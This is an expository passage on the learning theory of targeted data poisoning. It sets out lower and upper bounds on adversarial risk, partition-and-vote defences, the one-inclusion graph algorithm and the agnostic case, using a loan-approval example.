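Some cap is necessary because a learner that tosses a fair coin for every test example, unseen by the adversary, errs only half the time. But 1/100 is far lower than the cap needs to be, and it isn't an estimate of the most harm poisoning can do. The construction works as long as the rare groups' shares add up to at most 1. For d = 10, this allows η up to about 22%, where the same proof gives a risk of 1/8.

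### Why the groups have to be rare

The following worked example, which is not from the literature, changes the group sizes to show how much the result depends on the skewed distribution.

Suppose the ten occupations are now equally common, so that each has about 1,000 of the 10,000 records. The adversary can erase the evidence about beekeepers by flipping each of their labels with probability 1/2, which takes about 500 changes, or n/(2d). With a budget a little above 5% of the data, the adversary can do this for whichever occupation the test applicant has. Every learner is then wrong about that applicant half the time for some labelling.

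With a somewhat smaller budget, the adversary achieves almost nothing. Suppose the bank follows the majority of records in each occupation. After 400 flips, about 600 true records of beekeepers still outnumber the 400 false ones. The number of records per occupation varies by about 30 either way, so the jump in the adversary's success isn't perfectly sharp. But even at η = 4.5%, fewer than one test applicant in 1,000 is open to attack.

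The table shows the lowest risk that any learner can guarantee over all labellings when the learner knows the group sizes and the adversary can't see the learner's coin tosses. In the column for rare groups, each of the nine rare occupations has a share of η/2, so the population is different in every row.

| Corrupted fraction η | Corrupted count b | Ten equal groups | Nine rare groups | Bound from the theorem |
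|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | about 0 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 100 | about 0 | 2.25% | 0.31% |
| 2% | 200 | about 0 | 4.5% | 0.63% |
| 4% | 400 | about 0 | 9% | 1% |
| 6% | 600 | 50% | 13.5% | 1% |

With equal groups, the risk jumps from almost nothing to one half near η = 1/(2d). With rare groups, it grows in proportion to η because we fit the group size to the budget. If we fixed the rare occupations at 0.5% each and varied only the budget, the risk would jump here too, because an adversary with 10 changes could not outvote about 50 true records, while one with 100 could rewrite them all.

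The bank is better off with equal groups at 4% corruption, but with rare ones at 6%. In a population with groups of many sizes, the rise would probably be more gradual, because each increase in the attacker's budget would let the attack succeed against slightly larger groups.

### The bound as a count

The theorem also implies that a number of corrupted examples on the order of εn/d is enough to force an error of ε. Its constants give 32εn/d, for ε up to 1%. The tighter calculation for rare groups gives about 4εn/(d − 1), provided that this is more than a handful of examples. With n = 10,000, d = 10 and ε = 1%, these formulas give 320 and 44 examples.

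An untargeted adversary with the powers of nasty noise needs to corrupt a fraction ε/2 of the examples to force an error of ε on a learner with fixed labels. For an error of 1%, that is 50 examples in 10,000, hardly more than the 44 for a targeted attacker. Knowing the target becomes a large advantage when d is large. Suppose the bank has a million records and distinguishes 1,000 occupations, of which 999 are rare and have about 20 records each. Then 40 changes are almost always enough to rewrite all the records of any one rare occupation. The rare occupations together have 2% of the applicants, so under this attack every learner has a risk of at least about 1% for some labelling. The untargeted adversary would need about 5,000 changes to force the same error.

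The untargeted adversary can't use the same small attack, because it doesn't know which of the 999 occupations to spoil. Spoiling them all would take about 10,000 changes, even if it flipped only half the labels in each. The targeted adversary has to change labels in only one occupation, but the risk includes all 999 because any of them could have been the target.

The VC dimension, d, limits how many groups this argument can use. With more than d groups, the class can't produce every combination of labels. A learner can then sometimes infer one group's label from clean records of other groups, so the adversary might have to corrupt those records as well.

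Since η = b/n, the product ηd equals b × d/n, and d/n is roughly the best error that a learner can guarantee without an attack. Up to constants, each corrupted example therefore raises the guaranteed error by about its value on clean data. For halfspaces in the plane, where d = 3, 10,000 clean records give a guaranteed error of about 0.03%, and 100 corrupted records raise it to the order of 3%.

### When the adversary may only add true examples

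The attack on the beekeepers uses only false records. An adversary who could add only true records could do no harm in that example, because more true records of beekeepers would help the bank. One might hope that checking the labels of all incoming data would remove the dependence on d for other classes too.

In *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021), Blum, Hanneke and colleagues studied an adversary who sees the training set and the test example and can add up to t examples, all with correct labels. They proved that even with correct labels, some classes require a training set of order dt/ε, whatever the learner, to keep the attackable share of test examples below ε.

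The construction uses circles of one fixed size on the surface of a ball. Each hypothesis assigns one label to a single circle and the other label to the rest of the surface. The learner doesn't know which circle is the true one or which label it has. All the data on the surface come from the true circle, and the remaining data sit at an irrelevant point off the surface.

Suppose the true circle has label 1, and the target x lies on it but is not in the training set. The adversary copies the training points on the circle and rotates the copies by half a turn around the line from the ball's centre through x. The copies land on another circle of the same size, which touches the true circle only at x. They lie off the true circle, so their correct label is 0, and the adversary adds them to the training set with that label.

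The learner now sees points labelled 1 on one circle and points labelled 0 on the other. Either every point on the first circle has label 1 and everything else has label 0, or every point on the second circle has label 0 and everything else has label 1. The target lies on both circles, so its label is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. By symmetry the two cases are equally likely, so any learner is wrong about the target half the time.

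The attack requires one added example for each training example on the circle. Blum and colleagues make the circle rare enough that it contains t/8 training examples on average, so the adversary can usually afford the attack. To get a higher VC dimension, they use k separate balls, each with its own circle, and the class then has d = 5k. The circles together have a share kt/(8n) of the data, and the expected attackable share is more than 3kt/(64n). In terms of the VC dimension, the share exceeds ε whenever

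n < 3dt/(320ε),

for any ε up to 3/8. With d = 50, n = 10,000 and t = 100, this gives an attackable share of about 0.5%.

The dependence on d, t and ε is nearly the best possible, because Blum and colleagues also give a learner that works for every class with a sample of order dt/ε, up to logarithmic factors. This learner withstands t examples from the adversary equally well whether their labels are true or false. They conclude that, for the hardest classes of each VC dimension, requiring the adversary to label its examples truthfully helps the learner little.

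The lower bound for true labels covers fewer classes than the one for false labels. Hanneke and colleagues' bound applies to every non-trivial class, including the rules based on ten occupations. The bound of Blum and colleagues applies to classes built for the purpose. Checking labels might therefore help a great deal in a particular application, depending on whether true examples there can mislead the learner about other examples. (If the adversary can add unlimited true examples, some classes of finite VC dimension become impossible to learn.)

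### Halfspaces, where accurate learners are wrong almost everywhere

Gao and colleagues show that, for halfspaces, an adversary who can flip any fixed fraction η of the labels, however small, can drive the risk of a PAC learner arbitrarily close to 1. This result is consistent with the existence of a learner with risk at most 42ηd, although the two seem to conflict until the theorem is stated exactly.

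The theorem concerns halfspaces in three dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, a class with d = 3. For any small σ, every PAC learner on clean data, proper or improper, has a risk of at least 1 − √σ on a certain distribution, with probability at least 1 − √σ over the clean training set. This holds once n is large enough for the learner to have clean error at most ησ/6 with probability at least 1 − σ/2.

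In the proof, half of the data lie on a horizontal circle above the origin and have label 1, and the other half lie on an identical circle below the origin and have label 0. A horizontal plane through the origin separates them. The adversary picks a short arc around the target that contains a share η/3 of the data, and the arc directly opposite it on the other circle. It flips the labels on both arcs, which takes about 2ηn/3 changes.

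A slightly tilted plane through the origin now fits the corrupted data perfectly, so the corrupted sample looks exactly like a clean sample from another distribution labeled by that plane. A PAC learner must do well on every distribution that the class fits, including this one, so it learns the flipped labels on nearly the whole arc and gets the target wrong.

This argument covers proper learners directly. If a halfspace gives the midpoint of the arc its original label, it must disagree with the flipped labels on at least half of each arc. An improper learner could give the original label to the midpoint alone. The adversary prevents this by placing the arc at random, so the target may be anywhere in it.

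The same reasoning gives a rough formula. If a learner has average error at most e on every distribution that the class fits, it disagrees with the flipped labels on a share of at most e/(η/3) of the arc. So its risk under attack is at least about

1 − 3e/η.

For the one-inclusion graph algorithm, e is at most d/(n + 1). With η = 1% and 3,000 training examples, e is at most 0.1% and the risk is at least about 70%. With 30,000 examples, e is at most 0.01% and the risk is at least about 97%. The bound on the risk rises because a learner that makes fewer errors on clean data also learns more accurately from the adversary's examples.

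The learner with risk at most 42ηd can keep its risk that low because its clean error need not go to zero. At η = 0.1%, its risk on halfspaces is at most 12.6% for any n ≥ 1,000. By the formula above, its clean error must then be at least about 0.03% on some distribution, however much data it has, and may well be higher. Gao and colleagues note that, by their proof, any robust learner must accept an error of order η.

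A learner can be accurate on clean data without being this vulnerable. If the bank picks the income cutoff with the fewest mistakes, its clean error also goes to zero as n grows, but its targeted risk stays at about 4η because the cutoff can move only up or down. On the two circles, the plane can tilt in any direction, and for every point some small tilt changes how that point is classified.

With η = 1%, each tilt flips arcs that contain about 0.7% of the distribution, so a learner that misclassifies the target still classifies about 99.3% of fresh examples correctly. Someone who measured only overall accuracy would have little reason to suspect an attack, even though the adversary could have chosen almost any other target just as easily.

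## Can any learner reach this limit?

Yes, a learner designed by Hanneke and colleagues reaches it up to a constant factor. It splits the training data into many small parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. For every class of VC dimension d, its adversarial risk is at most 42ηd on every distribution that some hypothesis in the class fits perfectly. The learner builds on a method of Gao and colleagues, who studied adversaries whose budget b becomes a negligible share of the training set as the set grows.

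### When the adversary's share shrinks to zero

Gao and colleagues give two learners that keep every PAC learnable class learnable when the attacker's budget b grows more slowly than the training set size n, for example when b = √n.

One of these learners picks √(n/b) training examples at random and trains only on those. The chance that this subsample contains any of the b corrupted examples is at most √(b/n). With n = 1,000,000 and b = 1,000, the learner trains on about 32 examples and has at most a 3.2% chance of drawing a corrupted one. As n grows, the subsample gets larger and this chance falls, so the risk goes to zero.

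This learner needs private randomness, meaning that the adversary must not know which examples it will draw. An adversary who knew could replace all 32. The method is simple, though, and it keeps a proper learner proper because it returns the hypothesis the original learner finds on the subsample.

The other learner keeps nothing secret from the adversary. It splits the data into about √(bn) parts of √(n/b) examples each, trains a model on every part and predicts by majority vote. With the same numbers, there are about 31,600 parts of about 32 examples. An adversary who changes 1,000 examples can affect at most 1,000 parts, or 3.2% of the votes. Gao and colleagues show that once the parts are large enough, at least two thirds of the models are right on almost every test example, so changing a few per cent of the votes doesn't alter the result. The size of the majority also provides a certificate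 for each prediction, but the learner is improper.

If the adversary can also reorder the data, splitting it by position fails, because moving the first example to the end shifts all the others by one place and changes every part. Gao and colleagues therefore use a hash function to assign each example to a part based on its content. To keep identical examples from all landing in the same part, they number the copies and include that number in the hash.

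Both learners need a lot of data. With a budget of b = √n, each part has only n^(1/4) examples. If the original learner needs 100 clean examples to reach some accuracy, the robust learner needs on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million.

### Stable partition and vote

If the adversary controls a fixed share η of the data, the parts in this scheme have 1/√η examples, however large n is. At η = 0.01%, that is 100 examples. Hanneke and colleagues observed that the parts can be much larger, because a majority vote can survive the loss of a constant share of its voters. Their algorithm, called stable partition and vote, has three steps:

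1. Split the training set into about 7ηn consecutive parts of about 1/(7η) examples each.
2. Train the same base learner on each part.
3. Give every test example the label that most of the resulting models choose.

At η = 0.01%, each part now has about 1,430 examples. The adversary can reach a seventh of the parts, up from 1%, but the models are far more accurate.

The key lemma says that the adversarial risk of the vote is at most six times the base learner's clean error on about 1/(7η) examples. Call that clean error e. The proof starts by counting wrong votes before the adversary has done anything:

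1. On a random test example, each model trained on clean data is wrong with probability at most e. The expected share of wrong votes is therefore at most e. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of the votes are wrong is at most 6e.
2. The adversary changes at most ηn examples and so reaches at most ηn of the roughly 7ηn parts. Allowing for rounding, this is at most a sixth of the votes.
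3. If fewer than a sixth of the votes were wrong on the clean data, fewer than a third are wrong after the attack, and the majority is still right. The adversary can therefore succeed only in the cases counted in step 1, which have probability at most 6e.

The untouched parts may not be a random sample, because the adversary sees all the data before choosing which parts to corrupt. The proof therefore counts the wrong votes in the clean data and then assumes that the adversary changes as many correct votes to wrong ones as its budget allows. The same count covers every corruption within the budget, so it doesn't matter that the adversary knows the test example.

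Voting makes the bank's income cutoff harder to poison. When the bank approved anyone at or above the lowest income of a borrower who repaid in all 10,000 records, one planted record was enough for an adversarial risk of at least 30%. If the bank instead splits the records into 700 parts of about 14, applies the same rule to each and takes a majority vote, an adversary with 100 changes can change at most 100 of the 700 votes. Every model trained on an unaltered part refuses applicants below the true cutoff, so the majority still refuses them.

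The remaining risk falls on good applicants just above the true cutoff. A model refuses them if its 14 records include nobody who repaid on an income as low as theirs. The adversary needs about 250 models to be wrong about an applicant already. This happens only for roughly the 7% of the population just above the cutoff, so the adversarial risk is about 7%. The lemma guarantees only that the risk is at most 40%, since the base learner's clean error on 14 records is at most 1/15. The bank that picks the cutoff with the fewest mistakes still does better, at about 4%.

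### The one-inclusion graph

The lemma works with any base learner, so the best guarantee comes from the learner with the lowest clean error. Hanneke and colleagues use the one-inclusion graph algorithm, whose expected error after training on m clean examples is at most d/(m + 1).

This algorithm handles one test point at a time. It lists every labelling of the m training points and the test point that some hypothesis in the class produces. Each labelling becomes a vertex of a graph, and an edge joins two labellings if they differ on exactly one point. The algorithm then gives every edge a direction without looking at the training labels. The training labels rule out all but one or two labellings. If one is left, the algorithm predicts the test point's label in that labelling. If two are left, they differ only on the test point, so an edge joins them, and the algorithm predicts the test point's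 label in the labelling the edge points to.

For income cutoffs and four applicants ordered from lowest to highest income, the possible labellings are 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111, which form a path. If every arrow points towards the labelling with fewer approvals, the algorithm refuses an applicant whenever the records are consistent with both answers. This is the rule that approves anyone whose income is at least the lowest income of a borrower who repaid.

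*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) gives the proof of the error bound. The m + 1 points come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the test point. The correct labelling is one of the vertices. The algorithm errs on a test point only if the arrow on that point's edge leads away from the correct vertex. If at most d arrows leave any vertex, the algorithm errs for at most d of the m + 1 possible test points, so its expected error is at most d/(m + 1).

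On the path of cutoffs, at most one arrow leaves each vertex, which matches d = 1. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that for every class of VC dimension d, the arrows can be chosen so that at most d leave each vertex. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) briefly sketches why. The graph and all its subgraphs have at most d times as many edges as vertices, so every edge can be assigned to one of its two ends without any vertex receiving more than d.

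With about 1/(7η) examples in each part, the clean error is at most 7ηd. Multiplying this by six gives 42ηd, the bound of Hanneke and colleagues. The learner is deterministic, so the bound holds even if the adversary knows everything about it.

The guarantee depends only on the base learner's average error. This matters because an unlucky choice of arrows can give the algorithm an error of about one half on roughly one training sample in m, as *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* shows. A few such failures do little harm in a vote among many models.

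Without the partition, the one-inclusion graph algorithm gives no protection, as the two-circle example showed for halfspaces. Larsen and colleagues also found that, in a class with d = 1, an adversary can raise the algorithm's expected error to 1/4 by adding as many correctly labelled examples as there were clean ones. The adversary doesn't need to know the test point.

The algorithm is also impractical for all but small problems, because the number of labellings of m points can be as large as about (em/d)^d, where e is here the base of natural logarithms. For d = 50 and m = 35,000, this is more than 10¹⁶⁰. For halfspaces, the support vector machine, which separates the data with the widest possible margin, is much faster. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1974 that it also has expected error at most d/(m + 1) in the realizable setting, so a vote among support vector machines has the same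 42ηd guarantee. For other classes, each model can be any hypothesis that fits its part of the data, but this adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

### The gap in the constants

Suppose a class has VC dimension d = 50, the training set has a million examples, and we want an adversarial risk of at most 1%. Without an adversary, the expected error would be at most 0.005%. The upper bound gives

42 × 50 × b/1,000,000 ≤ 0.01,

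so the guarantee covers b = 4 corrupted examples. The learner would train 28 models on about 35,700 examples each. The lower bound of ηd/32 reaches 1% only at b = 6,400. With 5 to 6,399 corrupted examples, neither theorem settles whether some learner can keep its risk at or below 1% on every distribution.

Much of this gap comes from simplifications in the proofs. The upper-bound proof keeps at least two thirds of the votes correct, although just over half would be enough. If the learner uses 4b parts instead of 7b, the adversary can change a quarter of the votes, and the majority stays right if fewer than a quarter were wrong before the attack. By Markov's inequality, the risk is at most four times the base learner's clean error, which is at most 4ηd. The bound falls to 16ηd and covers 12 corrupted examples. No other number of parts gives a better constant with this argument.

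The sharper form of the lower bound, η(d − 1)/16, reaches 1% at about 3,270 corrupted examples. The attack that flips each label in a rare group with probability 1/2 needs only about 240 to reach 1%, allowing for chance variation in the group sizes.

| Corrupted examples in a million | Can a learner guarantee a risk of at most 1% when d = 50? |
|---|---|
| up to 4 | Yes, by the published bound of 42ηd |
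| 5 to 12 | Yes, by the same argument with 4b parts |
| 13 to about 240 | Unknown |
| about 240 to 6,399 | No, by the sharper calculations for rare groups |
| 6,400 or more | No, by the published bound of ηd/32 |

The uncertain range now spans a factor of about 20, down from 1,600. Hanneke and colleagues list the exact constant as an open problem. In 2025, Chornomaz and colleagues still described the realizable rate as known up to constant factors, and no work since then appears to have improved the constants.

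The number of corrupted examples that these guarantees cover is proportional to n/d. With a million examples and a target of 1%, even the bound of 16ηd doesn't cover a single corrupted example once d exceeds 625. This limit applies to what the argument can guarantee for all distributions, and the risk on a particular distribution can be lower. For income cutoffs, the vote with 7ηn parts had a risk of about 7η, compared with a guarantee of 42η, and the base learner's errors may be similarly harmless in other cases. An easier distribution, such as one with a wide margin, can also lower the clean error and therefore the lemma's bound.

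### Learners that must return a rule from the class

A bank may need an approval rule that it can state simply, such as one straight line in the plane of income and debt. A vote among many lines is not such a rule, so the bank needs a proper learner, which always outputs a single rule from the chosen class. On clean data, requiring a proper learner weakens the guarantee by at most a logarithmic factor, but nobody knows how much it weakens the guarantee under targeted poisoning.

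For income cutoffs, picking the cutoff with the fewest mistakes is a proper method with a risk of only about 4η. For halfspaces, the attack on the two circles makes the same method wrong on almost every test example.

Hanneke and colleagues instead take the vote and look for a single hypothesis that agrees with it wherever the vote is nearly unanimous. Whether one exists depends on the projection number of the class, which Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) study in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*. This number is the smallest whole number k, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of hypotheses from the class, some hypothesis in the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent.

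For straight lines in the plane, k is 4. To see that 3 is too small, take the four corners of a square, with the ends of one diagonal labelled 1 and the ends of the other labelled 0. No line separates these labels, but if we change the label of any one corner, a line does. This gives us four lines, one for each corner. At every corner, three of the lines give the original label and one gives the opposite label. Only a quarter of the lines disagree with the majority at each corner, which is less than a third, yet no single line agrees with the majority at all four corners.

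To see that 4 is enough, suppose there are finitely many possible applicants, and consider the points where fewer than a quarter of the voters dissent. For any four or fewer of these points, at least one voter agrees with the vote at all of them. Each voter is a line, so some line separates the labels of those points. By Kirchberger's theorem, if a line separates the labels of every four or fewer points in a finite set, then one line separates the labels of the whole set. Some line therefore agrees with the vote at every point where fewer than a quarter dissent.

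The proper learner uses about 5kηn parts, so the adversary can affect at most 1/(4k) of the votes. By Markov's inequality, fewer than 1/(4k) of the votes were wrong before the attack, except with probability at most 4k times the base learner's clean error. In the remaining cases, fewer than 1/(2k) of the votes are wrong after the attack, so the vote is right and the single hypothesis agrees with it. The adversarial risk is therefore at most 4k times the clean error of the base learner trained on about 1/(5kη) examples.

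For halfspaces, Hanneke and colleagues use the support vector machine as the base learner and set k = d, which gives a risk of at most 20ηd³. This k is slightly too small, because lines in the plane have d = 3 but need k = 4, as the square shows. Kirchberger's theorem gives k = d + 1 in every dimension, so the bound becomes 20ηd(d + 1)², which still grows as d³.

In the plane, this bound is 960η, compared with 126η for the vote. If one of the bank's 10,000 records is corrupt, the proper learner is guaranteed a risk of at most 9.6%, and the vote at most 1.26%. With d = 50 and a million examples, the proper learner's bound exceeds 100% for a single corrupted example, so it is uninformative.

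A bank that can keep its random choices secret may do better with the subsampling method of Gao and colleagues, which also returns a single line. If it trains a support vector machine on k random records, where k now stands for the size of the subsample, the risk is at most

kη + d/(k + 1).

The first term bounds the chance of drawing a corrupted record, and the second is the clean error. The best choice of k is about √(d/η), which makes the risk at most 2√(ηd). For one corrupt record in 10,000, the bank would train on about 170 records and have a risk of at most 3.5%. With d = 50 and one corrupted example in a million, the bound is 1.4%. For small η, a bound of 2√(ηd) is far worse than one proportional to ηd. As Chornomaz and colleagues point out, an ordinary learner may change its answer completely if a few corrupted examples get into a small subsample, so the argument has to count every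 such case as an error.

Some simple classes have a large projection number. Suppose the bank must approve exactly one of 1,000 occupations. This class has d = 1, because no rule in it approves two occupations. A majority vote over all 1,000 possible rules refuses every occupation, with only one vote to approve each. No rule in the class refuses every occupation, so the projection number is 1,000, and the method's bound is useless unless η is tiny.

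Bousquet and colleagues found that, under general conditions, a proper learner can avoid the extra logarithmic factor on clean data exactly when a closely related quantity, the dual Helly number, is finite. This number is the smallest k such that every set of labelled points that no hypothesis fits has a subset of at most k points that no hypothesis fits.

The best known lower bound for proper learners is still the one for all learners, which grows linearly with d. For halfspaces, the best known upper bound proportional to η grows as d³. Hanneke and colleagues left open how the optimal bound depends on d, and no later result appears to have settled it.

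## What changes when no hypothesis fits the data perfectly?

Borrowers with identical files don't always behave alike, so no rule can predict perfectly for a real bank. In this agnostic setting, for every deterministic learner there is a distribution on which a targeted adversary can make it wrong almost every time. The share of the data the adversary must change shrinks as the training set grows. Learners that make random choices do much better. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the best of them keep the excess error to order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can improve on this rate.

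Excess error compares the learner under attack with OPT. Gao and colleagues considered comparing the learner instead with the best that any learner achieves under the same attack, but found this unnatural because the other learner could be tailored to the distribution.

### Predicting one toss of a poisoned coin

Suppose all applicants have the same file, and a share p of them would repay. The bank can only approve everyone or refuse everyone, so its class has two hypotheses. Predicting whether the next applicant repays is like predicting one toss of a biased coin from n earlier tosses. Hanneke and colleagues describe this as a game in which the adversary picks p, sees all the tosses (including the one to be predicted), and changes at most ηn of the earlier ones. If the bank knew p, it would approve everyone when p is above one half and refuse everyone otherwise, so OPT is the smaller of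 p and 1 − p.

If p is 0 or 1, the majority of the records gives the right answer for any η below one half, but the majority is easy to overturn when p is close to one half. With 10,000 records and p = 50%, the number of repaid loans averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. An adversary who can change 100 records can choose which outcome has the majority in about 98% of samples. A bank that follows the majority is wrong about 98% of applicants, although OPT is 50%.

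The adversary must know the outcome y as well as the file x for this attack. Knowing only the file, it could do no harm at p = 50%, because any answer is wrong half the time. A loan applicant may well know whether he intends to repay, but other attackers may not know the true label of a noisy case in advance.

### Every deterministic learner has a weak point

Hanneke and colleagues show that the bank would have the same problem with any deterministic rule, however elaborate. Let α(p) be the probability that the learner answers 1 after n clean tosses with bias p. If the learner answers 1 even when every toss is 0, it is always wrong at p = 0, where OPT is zero. Likewise, a learner that answers 0 when every toss is 1 is always wrong at p = 1, where OPT is also zero. For any other learner, α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1. Since α is a polynomial in p, it is continuous, so α(q) = 1/2 for some bias q.

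At bias q, half of all samples lead to each answer. Michel Talagrand's 1995 theorem on concentration in product spaces (spaces of independent draws) then shows that almost every sample is close to both halves. For any set of samples with probability 1/2, changing at most b examples is enough to turn all but a share 2e^(−b²/n) of samples into members of the set. With b = √(n ln 2n), the exceptions have probability 1/n.

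For 10,000 tosses, b is 315, or 3.15% of the data. For a million tosses, b is about 3,800, or 0.38%. A larger training set helps an adversary who controls a fixed fraction of the data, because the number of examples they control grows as n while chance variation in the sample grows only as √n.

The learner's error at bias q is at least 1 − 1/n, and OPT is at most 1/2, so

error ≥ 2·OPT − 1/n.

Hanneke and colleagues summarise their theorem as an error of at least 2·OPT, while Chornomaz and colleagues later describe it as an error close to 1. Both describe the same result, in which the error is close to 1 and OPT is at most about 1/2. The factor of two also applies when OPT is smaller. If only 2% of applicants have the unpredictable file and everyone else is predictable, OPT is 1% and the adversary can raise the error to about 2%.

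An adversary with a larger budget can start from a more predictable coin. Suppose q is at most 1/2 and the adversary picks the bias p = q − η′. It then turns each 0 into a 1 with probability η′/(1 − p), so the sample has the same distribution as one with bias q, and overturns the answer as before. The error is at least 1 − 2/n, while OPT is at most 1/2 − η′. If 40% of applicants repay and a bank follows the majority of a million records, changing about 10.6% of the records is enough to make the bank wrong about nearly every applicant.

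### Earlier attacks with about √n replacements

Concentration had already produced attacks on single test examples. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, considered a deterministic learner that gets a chosen example wrong with some small probability f over the clean training set. They proved that an adversary can raise this probability to 1 − g by replacing at most

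√(n · ln(1/(fg)))

training examples, all with correctly labelled ones. With n = 10,000, about 304 replacements raise a 1% chance of failure to 99%. The argument is again that almost every training set is within a few changes of one that makes the learner fail.

Finding those changes might have required unlimited computing power. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gave a polynomial-time version of the attack, but it worked only when the initial chance of failure was fairly large. In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) extended it to any chance of failure above 1/n, or above any other fixed power of 1/n, and the number of changes it makes is the best possible up to a constant. Their algorithm goes through the training set in order. Whether it changes an example depends on how much that example affects the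 chance of failure, given the changes so far, and it doesn't need the examples still to come.

The deterministic vote that reaches risk 42ηd in the realizable setting survives these attacks because its chance of failure on most test examples is far smaller than 1%. By the formula, the chance of failure on an example can stay below one half after 10,000 changes in a million only if it was below about 10⁻⁴³ on clean data. A vote among tens of thousands of models easily achieves this when each model is right 99% of the time. In the coin problem, no deterministic learner can give the same answer that reliably at every bias, because α has to pass through 1/2 somewhere.

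### What a deterministic learner can still guarantee

A bank with a deterministic learner can treat the borrowers the best rule misclassifies as additional corrupted records. The corrupted share is then about OPT + η, so the realizable guarantee gives a risk of order d(OPT + η). With d = 10, OPT = 2% and η = 0.1%, this is 21%, ignoring constant factors.

Hanneke and colleagues removed the factor d from OPT by using partition and vote with a version of the one-inclusion graph algorithm that tolerates noisy labels. On m clean examples, this algorithm has error at most C(OPT + d/m) for some constant C. The vote multiplies the base learner's error by at most six, so its adversarial risk is at most

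6C·OPT + 42Cηd.

The proof doesn't give a value for C, but C must be at least 1, so the guarantee is never better than six times OPT. If a bank's best rule errs on more than a sixth of applicants, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The true factor for deterministic learners is at least 2, by the coin argument. Hanneke and colleagues left open its exact value and whether randomness would help.

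### Giving the answer at random

The bank can draw 101 of its 10,000 records at random and follow their majority, without the adversary knowing in advance which ones it will draw. The adversary can still change 100 records, or 1% of the total, but on average only about one of them ends up in the subsample. The number of repaid loans in the subsample varies by about 5 by chance, so one changed record rarely alters the majority. At p = 50%, the adversary can raise the bank's error only to about 58%.

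Chornomaz and colleagues use a smoother method for their general learner. Instead of drawing records, it draws a hypothesis h with probability proportional to

e^(−t·L(h)),

where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. A hypothesis with more mistakes is less likely to come up, and the number t controls how quickly its chance falls. For two hypotheses and η = 1%, their formula sets t at about 8.3. If 51% of the records show a repaid loan, this bank approves with probability 54%. At 60% it approves with probability 84%.

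The table gives the error under attack of several banks with 10,000 records, when the adversary can change 100 of them.

| Learner | 50% repay | 60% repay | 70% repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule, no attack (OPT) | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Majority of all records | 98% | 40% | 30% |
| Majority of 101 random records | 58% | 42% | 30% |
| Hypothesis drawn by its mistakes | 54% | 45% | 32% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

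Taking the majority of all records is the best of these methods when the answer is clear, but by far the worst when it isn't. Across all values of p, its largest excess error is about 48 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for the majority of 101 records and 6.6 for a hypothesis drawn with a probability that depends on its mistakes.

For a general class of VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that some randomized learner has excess error at most

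36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη))

on every distribution, as long as η is below 1/(4d) and the adversary can change at least one example. They also proved that for every learner, randomized or not, some distribution forces an excess error of at least √(dη)/36, provided that η is below 1/d and n is at least (6/η) · ln(64/√(dη)).

### Why random choices can't remove the square root

A learner in the coin problem has to change its answer from 0 to 1 as p increases. The adversary can exploit an abrupt change, but a gradual one causes many mistakes even without an attack.

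To measure this trade-off, Chornomaz and colleagues use an oblivious adversary, which sees the test toss and then changes the coin's bias p by at most η. The learner gets n unaltered tosses of the new coin. An ordinary adversary can imitate this by altering each toss independently with a small probability. If it is allowed to alter up to a 2η fraction of the tosses, it almost never reaches that limit, so a lower bound for the oblivious adversary also holds for the ordinary one, with slightly worse constants. The formal definition comes from *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024), which compares the two kinds of adversary in a more general framework.

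Let F(p) be the probability that the learner answers 1 when the tosses it sees have bias p. The adversary lowers the bias to p − η if the test toss is 1 and raises it to p + η if the test toss is 0. The excess error is then at least half of F(p + η) − F(p − η).

If η = 1%, the biases from 40% to 60% span ten steps of two percentage points each. If F rises by Δ over the whole range, it rises by Δ/10 per step on average, and the average excess error at the midpoints of the steps is at least 5% × Δ. At 40% and 60%, a wrong answer adds 20 points of excess error even without an attack, and the average excess error at these two ends is 10% × (1 − Δ). Since raising Δ increases the first bound and reduces the second average, the best compromise is Δ = 2/3, which still leaves an excess error of at least 3.3% at some bias.

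For general η, the range has width 2√η and contains 1/√η steps of width 2η, so the same reasoning gives an excess error of order √η. (The published proof also allows somewhat narrower ranges, for which its last inequality can fail, but ranges close to this width repair it.)

### From one coin to d coins

In a class of VC dimension d, the adversary can treat the d points of a shattered set as d separate coins. Suppose the bank's ten occupations are equally common, each with its own share of borrowers who repay, and the adversary can change 1,000 of the bank's million records, so η = 0.1%. If the test applicant is a beekeeper, the adversary makes all 1,000 changes among the 100,000 records of beekeepers and corrupts 1% of them. In general, the corrupted share within the target's group is dη, and replacing η with dη in the one-coin result gives √(dη).

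In the realizable setting, ten equally common occupations were almost perfectly safe at η = 0.1% because the adversary had to outvote a unanimous group. When about half of a group repays, the vote is already close, so the attack can work even if the groups are common.

As in the realizable setting, the argument fails if the bank can learn something about beekeepers from the other nine occupations. For example, if the adversary gave all ten occupations the same share, the bank could estimate that share from all the records together, and the 1,000 changes would have little effect.

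The adversary therefore draws each occupation's share independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner. In the example with one coin, it can pick one of the two ends with probability 1/3 and one of the ten midpoints with probability 2/3. The average excess error is then at least 3.3%, whatever Δ is. Chornomaz and colleagues give the ends and the midpoints equal weight, which is slightly less effective here. Because the draws are independent, the average excess error over all ten occupations is still at least about 3.3%, so for any given learner, at least one combination of shares causes an excess error that large.

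Each occupation has 12 possible shares, so there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, combinations, whatever n is. Since this number is finite, at least one combination is bad for infinitely many n, as in the realizable setting. The learner may still do better at some training sizes in between.

### A learner for every class of finite VC dimension

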